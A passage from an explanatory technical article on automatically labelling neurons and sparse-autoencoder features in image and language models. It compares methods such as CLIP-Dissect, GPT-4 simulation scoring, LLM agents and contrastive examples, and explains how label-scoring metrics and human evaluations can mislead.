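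Forty-four of the 64 units had no confirmed label. Dalal and colleagues ran the same tests on labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in each group of images. Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels that passed, compared with 12 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 successfully labelled more units than concept induction, 25 compared with 19, because it used some labels repeatedly. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applies the procedure to SUN2012, another collection of scenes.

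### Missing concepts and different images

If a concept is not on the list, the program returns the closest one that is, and the output does not indicate that the concept was missing. In the CLIP-Dissect tests, the average similarity in meaning between the assigned and correct names was 0.97 (1 would be identical) when the list contained the class names, but 0.53 when the list was 20,000 common English words. The second list has only single words, so it has no entry for "sea lion", for example.

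The choice of probing images also has a large effect. With the same network and class names, accuracy fell from 95% to 70.5% when the images came from Broden, and to 46.2% when they came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Labelling from hand-made marks would do even worse on a concept missing from the images, because its IoU would be 0. CLIP can sometimes identify such a concept. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, CLIP-Dissect still gave 46 of 118 dog-breed units the correct breed, presumably because other pictures resembled it in some ways.

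### What can be guaranteed

Yan and colleagues prove a limit on how far a score from a finite set of images can mislead. They assume that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are independent random draws from a larger population. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every concept's measured score is within $r$ of its score on the whole population. The chosen label's true score is therefore at most $2r$ below that of the best concept on the list. If the score is accuracy, the share of $n$ images on which the unit and the concept agree, then

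$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, the label is at most 0.046 worse than the best available. With 20,000 concepts, the bound rises only to 0.052.

The guarantee is much weaker for IoU, because $n$ then counts only the images where the unit is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 of these among the 10,000, the possible shortfall is 0.21. This makes the guarantee useless when typical scores are between 0.05 and 0.1, and reducing the shortfall to 0.02 would take about 53,000 such images. Accuracy can be estimated with fewer images, but it is a poor score for rare events, as sanity checks of scores confirm. For example, if a unit is active on 5% of images, a label that never applies is 95% accurate.

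The bound also implies that allowing all $5 \times 10^{34}$ formulas with ten concepts, instead of 1,105 single concepts, requires roughly eight times as many images to keep $r$ the same.

The theorem compares the label only with others on the list, so even the best label may describe the unit poorly. It also doesn't account for errors in the marks, whether they come from people or from CLIP, and it doesn't cover images from a different population.

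### How often the label changes

To measure stability, Yan and colleagues draw 100 new datasets from the probing images. Each is as large as the original, but some images appear several times and others not at all. They label the unit using each dataset and count how often each concept is chosen as the label. They then add concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95%.

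A second theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some margin $\Delta$. If each run is likely to pick the right concept, that concept will probably be picked often enough to be in the set. When the score is accuracy, with 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.05 limits the chance of error in one run to under 1%, but a margin of 0.03 gives no useful limit. The margin between near-synonyms such as "road" and "street" may be close to zero. The proof also assumes that the runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images.

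The experiments used three image classifiers. The table gives the average share of runs won by a unit's most frequent label, and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs:

| Network | Top label, Network Dissection | Top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90%, Network Dissection | Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
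| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

For ConvNeXt-Base, the label from a single run of Network Dissection would usually change if the images were drawn again. Some of these changes may be harmless swaps between related words, but they count fully toward the percentages. Checking labels with 100 resamples added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time, because the program computes the activations once and reuses them.

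A label that stays the same in every resample can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a unit that is labelled "lung opacity" but responds to a hospital's markings on the film. If the opacity and the markings nearly always occur together in the probing images, as "2 legs" and "feathers" did in the animals data, resampling can't separate them and the wrong label will look stable.

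## Labels written by language models

A language model can label a unit with a concept that isn't on a predefined list. Researchers give it the inputs that activate the unit most, and it describes what they seem to have in common, as a person would. There are too many of these labels to check by hand, so a second model usually tests them.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, give the details:

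1. **Record.** GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and a program records the neuron's activation on every token.
2. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one, and writes a short label.
3. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the label and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
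4. **Score.** The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In the third step, activations are on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4 assigns a probability $p_k$ to each whole number $k$ on that scale, and the prediction is their average:

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k\, p_k.$$

If GPT-4 assigns a probability of 0.7 to an activation of 8 and 0.3 to an activation of 0, the prediction is 5.6. The correlation depends only on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, so a label's score doesn't drop if all its predictions are too low by the same factor.

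Most neurons are inactive on most text, so random excerpts contain few activations to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). A label can score well on this mixture without fitting the neuron's weaker activations.

The labels scored 0.151 on average, and just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores were also lower in later layers and much lower for neurons in larger models.

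A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The label may be bad, the neuron may have no short description, or the simulator may fail to apply a good label. The team also tried a replacement test like the one Oikarinen and Weng later used for their weighted sums, putting the simulated activations in place of the real ones. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $D_{\text{simulated}}$ is the resulting change in GPT-2's output probabilities, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces every real one. This test is expensive, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

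The format in which the explainer is given the evidence also affects the quality of its labels, at least for weaker models. Listing an activation after every token took 2,338 tokens per label. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, which took 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average human rating from 3.49 to 4.31 out of 5. With GPT-4, the difference in ratings was not significant. The raters were five of the researchers, who did not know which prompt had produced which label.

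### Every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce labelled all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They kept OpenAI's general scheme but trained both the model that writes the labels and the model that tests them. Because these neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, they gave each neuron two labels, one for each sign. For one neuron, the most negative activations were on text about the Pacific coast of North America, and the most positive were on words such as "Eastern".

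The procedure divides a large collection of chats and web pages into three parts. From the first part, it takes 10 to 20 of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and marks the active tokens with brackets. The describer, a version of GPT-4o mini, writes 25 labels from these passages. The scorer then uses each label to predict activations on 25 passages from the second part, 20 top-activating and five random. The procedure keeps the label whose predictions correlate best with the neuron's actual activations. The third part is used for final tests.

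Choi and colleagues trained the describer on 2,000 neurons, using the best of 50 labels for each. They trained the scorer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict a neuron's real activations from a label and a text.

Writing many labels helps because single guesses vary so much in quality. For one neuron, five guesses included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability, which scored 0.08. The best guess, which scored 0.86, was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Training the describer reduces the number of guesses needed, since the untrained model would need about 150 to match the trained model's best of 50.

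To compare these labels with human ones, Choi and colleagues had four experts label a few neurons and chose the one whose labels consistently scored highest. This expert, who was one of the researchers, then labelled 100 random neurons in six hours, working from the same passages as the describer. They could check their scores and revise, which they did about three times per neuron. On new passages, the automated labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55. The automated label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

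Part of this lead may come from how the contest was set up. The describer had 25 attempts per label, while the person had about three. The scorer had also been trained on labels from a similar describer, so it may have favoured the style of the automated labels. Choi and colleagues tested for this bias by using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without special training, as the scorer. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated labels won for 65 neurons. The automated labels therefore kept a small lead, but the scores depend heavily on the scorer.

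The comparison is evidence that these labels predict a neuron's strongest activations about as well as labels written by a skilled person who spends a few minutes on each neuron. It doesn't show that 61% of the labels are correct, or that people could use them to predict activations, since no one tried. It also provides little evidence about weaker activations. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

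In 2024, the research group EleutherAI labelled sparse-autoencoder features and found that labels written from only the top-activating examples were too narrow. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activations took almost no extra work and did better on weaker activations.

### Similar inputs that leave the unit quiet

If many photographs of cartons also contain cats, a language model may give the label "cat" to a unit that responds to cartons. Adding contrastive examples, such as photographs of cats without cartons, helps correct the label in a way that more photographs of the same kind would not. Contrastive examples closely resemble the inputs that activate the unit but produce little activation.

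Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, use them twice to label units in image models. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the images that excite the unit most.
2. For each one, find the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average.
3. Show both sets to a model that processes images and text, and ask what is in the first set but not in the second.
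4. Add its answers to a list of candidate labels, and choose the candidate that best fits what distinguishes the two sets.

For the fourth step, let $\phi^+$ be CLIP's vector for an exciting image and $\phi^-$ its vector for the matching quiet one, both of length 1. The method subtracts what they share:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose the vectors had just two coordinates, one for cartons and one for cats. A cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8) and a cat alone (0, 1). Without subtraction, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.6, 0) and "carton" wins. The full method averages these vectors over all the pairs, giving more weight to the images that excite the unit most.

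To test the labels, Bouanani and colleagues generated images of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them, as a share of its maximum on real images. For units in ResNet-50, the share was 28.2% with SemanticLens, the method they extended, and 34.4% with the subtraction. It rose to 41.2% when the candidate list also included labels written from both sets of images. Adding labels written from the exciting images alone raised it to 39.1%, so most of that last improvement came from the new candidates rather than the contrast. Across four kinds of unit, the subtraction gave a relative improvement of 14% over SemanticLens and 6% over CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums still predicted activations over the whole range better.

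Subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. The method subtracted "animal" along with the habitat and chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

The same problem affected a model for detecting skin cancer, where the two sets of images were nearly identical by CLIP's measure and full subtraction did poorly. But contrastive examples were especially useful for writing this model's candidate labels. Adding candidates written with them raised the correlation with the units' activations by 35% on average across the labelling methods, compared with 13% for candidates written from exciting images alone. For one unit, several methods chose the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photographs were taken. The contrastive images were taken the same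 way, so the subtraction ruled out that label and left "longitudinal nail streaks".

### Proposing a label and testing it

The contrastive method chooses its comparison images from an existing collection. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, instead generate images to test each new idea. For each neuron, their program starts with a scoreboard of ten class names, five that excite the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. It then repeats a short loop:

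1. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
2. An image generator makes five pictures of it.
3. The program records the neuron's average activation on the pictures and adds the concept to the scoreboard with that score.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one last general concept that summarizes the top three. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. One neuron's scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" became the label.

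One benchmark measures how often a neuron responds more strongly to generated pictures of its label than to other images. LINE averaged 0.95 on it and CLIP-Dissect 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. LINE's winning label came from the language model for only 25% of the neurons and from the starting list of class names for the rest, so some of its lead probably comes from testing candidates directly on the neuron.

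The benchmark uses the same image generator as LINE, which gives LINE an advantage. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that LINE's score dropped when it used a different generator, but stayed above the other methods. They also measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on real photographs and how well its label fits them. LINE again came first overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047, against 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. A label whose generated images reliably excite a neuron may therefore poorly predict how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. LINE's search favours such labels because it looks for the highest average activation and doesn't penalise a concept for missing other things that excite the neuron.

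### Labels from what a unit promotes

All the labels so far are input-side labels, which describe what activates a unit but not what effect the unit has. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could make a capital letter more likely next, or it could keep count of sentences.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues have GPT-4o mini write output-side labels from either of the two kinds of evidence introduced earlier. One is a list of the 50 tokens that the unit's output vector promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The other is the effect of forcing the unit to a high activation. Their program runs the model under study on 32 short random texts with and without this change, averages the difference in each token's score, and gives GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

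They test an output-side label by fixing the unit at several different strengths while the model continues prompts such as "I think that". They do the same with two randomly chosen units. Another model then sees the label and the three sets of texts, and has to pick the set that matches. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the results for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the input test described earlier for comparison:

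| Evidence behind the label | Passes input test | Passes output test |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting texts | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Exciting texts, Transluce's labels | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Tokens the output vector promotes | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Token changes when the unit is fixed high | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds, labels joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Transluce's labels did best on the input test but only slightly better than guessing on the output test. Labels from promoted tokens scored about seven percentage points higher on the output test but still failed it more than half the time. The gains were larger for some sparse-autoencoder features. In the model Gemma-2 2B, combining all three labels raised the output score from 49.2% to 66.9% for features of the main internal vector, without lowering the input score.

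Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output-side label was a broader version of the input-side one, and for the other 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together.

*ADAG* (2026) uses separate prompts for a neuron's inputs and outputs, so one phrase doesn't have to describe both. Given the first prompt, a language model describes the kind of preceding text that activates the neuron. Given the second, it describes the continuations the neuron promotes, based on scores from −10 to 10.

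### Agents that design their own experiments

LINE always runs the same kind of test, but an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can choose each test based on what it has found so far. MAIA, a 2024 system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, gave GPT-4V tools to find the images that most strongly activate a unit, generate new images, edit them and record the results. If a unit seems to respond to dogs on grass, for example, the agent can remove the dog and check whether the activation falls. On artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, a one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people with the same tools.

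In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use an agent that keeps several competing labels for each feature. The agent tests each label with 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the labels that do badly. One feature was first labelled "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French. If several unrelated labels do about equally well, the agent reports the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one.

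A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Chance favoured the revisions, because each original label competed against up to four of them. With four revisions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. The revisions resemble one another, so the real baseline is probably lower, but the win rates alone don't measure how much the revisions improved the labels.

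In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent writes better explanations when it chooses its own experiments. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, explained attention heads and whole feed-forward layers rather than single neurons. For comparison, they gave the same model a fixed set of results from the same kinds of tools and had it write its explanation in one step. The agent did no better than this one-step version when both were measured against published human explanations in six tasks.

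Haklay and colleagues also found reasons to doubt the comparison. Some of the human explanations were wrong or incomplete. For example, researchers had called one attention head a "previous-token head", but the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 examples. Claude also seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one task. The result leaves open whether agents find better explanations, but it shows that extra experiments don't automatically produce them.

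Later systems require the agent to run stronger tests or let it reuse what it has learned. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has the agent make a prediction from its hypothesis, then intervene on the model to test it. If the prediction fails, the agent must start again with a new hypothesis. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can place every token in the vocabulary into short templates to find what activates a feature, then change the feature's activation in those contexts to see what it promotes. It saves strategies that worked and uses them on other features. The interpretability company Goodfire has also used agents to label neurons.

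Another approach describes all of a layer's activity at once. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn a whole activation vector into text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. The rebuilt vectors capture 60% to 80% of the variance, but the text sometimes makes false claims about the input, such as naming a king whom the input doesn't mention. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to identify a vector and still describe it wrongly.

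### What a label costs

Testing a label can cost far more than writing it. EleutherAI published prices for July 2024, when simulation required about 24,000 tokens of prompt per label. It proposed a cheaper test, detection, in which a model only judges whether a whole passage should activate the unit. The table converts these prices to single units and adds the work that other methods require:

| Method | Work per unit | Cost per unit |
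|---|---|---|
| Person, in Choi and colleagues' comparison | About three drafts, with scores | 3.6 minutes |
| Choi and colleagues | 25 drafts for each of two labels, with scores | $0.046 |
| EleutherAI, GPT-4o mini | One label, tested by detection | $0.0003 |
| EleutherAI, GPT-4o mini | One label, tested by simulation | $0.005 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One label, tested by simulation | $0.10 |
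| LINE | 11 proposals and 55 new images | Mostly computing time for images (88%) |
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds | Varies with the model |

A person who took 3.6 minutes per label would need nearly 14 years of full-time work to write one label for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce paid about $21,000 for language models to write two labels per neuron. Labels based on promoted tokens take even less computation to prepare, because collecting the evidence requires one matrix multiplication and no search through a dataset.

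People still choose the probing dataset, write the prompts and decide whether a label should describe inputs, outputs or both, and these choices determine what the labels can mean. Haklay and colleagues' agent started from a task and a list of components that researchers had already selected. In specialised fields, someone also has to check that the tools work for the subject. Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2 for skin-cancer images because the models they had used for ordinary photographs produced generic, non-medical labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect LINE to perform poorly where no good image generator exists.

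Judging the labels can also take expertise. Lee and colleagues did the rating themselves because they considered the task too complex for crowdworkers. They made 240 ratings for each of the two explainer models, and covered only neurons that OpenAI had already scored as relatively easy to explain.

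## How a label is scored, and how scores mislead

A person who reads the ten texts that excite a neuron most can check whether a label fits them. This leaves out every other text the label fits, and the neuron may be inactive on most of those. Suppose we run 10,000 inputs through a model. A unit fires on 100 of them, a proposed label is true of 400, and both hold for 90:

| | Label true | Label false | Total |
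|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unit silent | 310 | 9,590 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The label covers 90 of the 100 firings, so its recall is 90%. The unit fires on only 90 of the 400 inputs that the label describes, so its precision is 22.5%. Anyone who expected the unit to fire whenever the label applied would be wrong more than three times out of four. The F1 score combines the two figures and is low if either is low:

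$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.225}{0.9 + 0.225} = 0.36.$$

The intersection over union, which Network Dissection uses, is 90/410, or 0.22. If we write 1 for "fires" or "label true" and 0 otherwise, the correlation between unit and label is 0.44.

Accuracy is a poor score for rare events. The unit and the label agree on 90 + 9,590 of the 10,000 inputs, or 96.8%, but a label that is true of no input would agree with the unit on all 9,900 silent inputs and score 99%.

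Checking only top-activating examples would make this label look perfect. If the ten firings it misses are the weakest, the label fits all of the 90 strongest, and a rater who sees the top 15 or the top 50 will approve it every time. The rater never sees the 310 silent inputs, so a label such as "anything at all" would also pass. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this common way of rating labels measures only recall.

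### What each test leaves out

Over a whole dataset, the correlation used in simulation would penalise labels that are too broad or too narrow. But OpenAI usually tested labels on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If we treat each excerpt as one input from the table, the chance that none of the five random ones is among the 310 false alarms is $0.969^5$, or 85%, so a label with a precision of 22.5% would usually get a perfect score.

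In detection, a model judges whole passages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) scores detection by the share of correct answers on 50 passages that activate a unit and 50 random ones that don't. On such a test, our label would give the right answer for 90% of the active passages and 96.9% of the silent ones, for a score of about 0.93. Random silent passages make the test too easy, because few resemble what the label describes. Detection also doesn't check which word activates the unit.

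Fuzzing is meant to test whether a label fits the specific tokens that activate a unit. A program marks either those tokens or others, and a model uses the label to judge whether the right tokens are marked. When EleutherAI tried this, the scoring model could not recognise the wrongly marked examples, even though the program had chosen the wrong tokens at random.

In generation scoring, a model writes passages that fit the label, and the score is the share that activate the unit. This estimates precision, but only on the passages the model happens to write. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop after don't" would get a perfect score although it leaves out "stop" after "won't". The label "stop" is too broad, but it could also score well if the model happened to write only sentences with "don't stop".

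| Test | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Rating the top-activating examples | Label too broad; label wrong about weak activations |
| Simulation on top and random excerpts | Label too broad |
| Detection with random silent passages | Label too broad; right passage but wrong word |
| Fuzzing | Label too broad; wrong marks, if the scoring model is weak |
| Generation | Label too narrow |

### High scores on published labels

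Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this was a problem for the labels GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and each of these went into a test sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label.

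Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and F1 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels did contain information. But one neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" in one test sentence and inactive on "2003" in another. Within the sample, labels with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), partly because all the simulation scores were high.

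Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001", so half of the label is wrong. If 1% of random excerpts contain "2001", testing the label on five random excerpts will reveal the mistake only about 5% of the time. Testing it on a sentence written to contain "2001" will reveal the mistake immediately.

Their causal tests also compared groups of neurons. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they replaced the activations of a share of the neurons, chosen by the scores of labels that mention the concept, by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the concept, or at random. Except for numbers, replacing neurons chosen by label affected the model's answers about as much as replacing random ones. Replacing neurons chosen by activity had much larger effects. Redundancy between neurons therefore can't be the whole reason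 for the labels' poor result, since some groups of neurons did affect the answers and the labels were little help in finding them.

### Sanity checks for scores

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues put the many ways of scoring labels into the same form, which makes them easier to compare. They treat every test as a comparison between two lists, one of the unit's activations and one of whether the label is true of each input. Tests then differ in only four ways: the formula that compares the lists, the source of the second list (people, an annotated dataset or a model), the size of an input (a whole image, a pixel or a token), and the choice of inputs. This framework covers 18 scores from 19 earlier studies.

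They then check the formulas by damaging a correct label. The missing-labels test removes about half of the inputs that the label covers, at random. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers about twice as many. A sound score should fall both times. For the unit that fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the results would be:

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Accuracy |
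|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Half the cases missing | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 99.5% |
| Twice as many cases | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 99.0% |

Recall doesn't fall when a label becomes too broad, and precision doesn't fall when it becomes too narrow. Accuracy changes little in either case, especially for units that rarely fire. If a unit fires on one input in 1,000, narrowing a correct label so that it misses half of those inputs lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

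Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on units in image and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in every test. These are the shares for the real units:

| Score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
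| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

AUC is the chance that the label ranks a random active input above a random silent one, and researchers often use it for detection and fuzzing. Cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall at every threshold, also passed. The last row of the table shows that a sound formula can fail because of the inputs, since correlation passes on the full dataset but fails on the mixture of top and random inputs that simulation normally uses.

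The results were almost identical when the researchers broadened labels to real categories, such as replacing "dog" with "animal", which may be closer to the mistakes people make than random damage is. They also tested the scores on units whose correct labels are known, such as the class units in a final layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation computed on top and random inputs scored 0.66.

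The checks set a minimum standard, but they can't detect errors in the label's entries. This is a particular problem for tests that use generated pictures, because a picture made for the prompt "dog" may also contain grass that nobody has recorded. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such tests favour labels that are too specific. The benchmark on which LINE scored 0.95 has this bias too.

### Asking people about the whole dataset

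People can judge whether a label fits each input, but this usually costs too much. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one person's judgement of one image costs $0.004, so three judgements for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 for a single label. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost by changing which images people see and how their answers are combined.

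Random images are wasteful. With the unit in our table, 90 random inputs would include fewer than one firing on average. The correlation is the average of $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$ over all images, where $\bar a$ is the activation and $\bar c$ the label's entry, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Images for which this product is large affect the result most. The method therefore draws image $x$ with probability

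$$q(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\, \hat c(x)|,$$

plus a small amount that gives every image some chance. Here $\hat c$ is a guess at $\bar c$ from SigLIP, the image-text model that Oikarinen and Weng used for their weighted sums. To undo the bias, the method multiplies each image's contribution by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the probability under uniform sampling. An image that is ten times as likely to appear as under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight.

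Raters' mistakes also matter a great deal when a concept is rare. Suppose a rater is wrong 23% of the time and judges all 10,000 inputs in our table. The rater would correctly mark about 308 of the 400 inputs that fit the label, and wrongly mark about 2,208 of the other 9,600. The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, instead of taking a majority vote. If the starting probability is 5% and there are three raters, two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it to only 15%, while three "yes" answers raise it to 66%. A majority vote would treat the concept as definitely present in both cases. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP's judgement of the image.

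The study covered five labelling methods and 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, 1,000 labels in all. It cost $720, and reaching the same accuracy with random images and simpler ways of combining answers would have cost an estimated $108,000. The final version, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), reports a smaller saving, with a cost of $2,160 against about $90,000. The estimated error rate of raters rose from 13% to 23%, and the study used 180 images and three raters per label instead of 90 and two.

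The average correlations were low for every method:

| Method | 2025 version | Final version, answers combined with SigLIP | Final version, answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT, limited to one concept | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

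The 2025 column averages results with and without SigLIP's judgement. Linear Explanations is the weighted-sum method, INVERT chooses among the dataset's class names, and Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that activate a unit most strongly. The two methods that use language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers think this is because these two methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes the labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more.

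Linear Explanations comes first in every column, but its lead is less certain than it appears. It used SigLIP to choose its labels, and the same model also helped to choose the images and, in the middle column, to judge them. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant when the answers were combined without SigLIP. The order of the bottom three methods also changes between columns.

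A small human study may be less accurate than automated scoring. SigLIP alone estimated correlations about as accurately as 800 human judgements per label, so the researchers recommend automated scoring when fewer than 100 judgements can be collected. They recommend combining human judgements with SigLIP's scores when there are 100 to 1,000, and relying on people alone above that. The judges were Mechanical Turk workers, not specialists, so these recommendations would not suit labels for medical images.

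### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

An accurate label may still describe nothing the model learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models.

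The researchers also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token entered the trained model as a new random vector, and the scores were close to chance. A possible explanation for the high scores is that, in a model with random weights, the token "Tri" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers preserve much of this regularity. An autoencoder can pick it out, and the label "the token Tri" will be correct, but the label describes a regularity in the text rather than a result of training.

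Another measurement, of how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens, did separate the models. In the random copies, the activity was concentrated on one or a few tokens in every layer, while in the trained models it spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that average label scores can't show that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that they find nothing. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

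Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction in the model's internal space started out random and could turn by at most 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room for learning. Labels for these features averaged 0.87 on the detection test, against 0.90 for ordinary training. In a stricter version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature stayed random, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The result is strong evidence that 0.87 is an unimpressive score, but weaker evidence that training contributes nothing.

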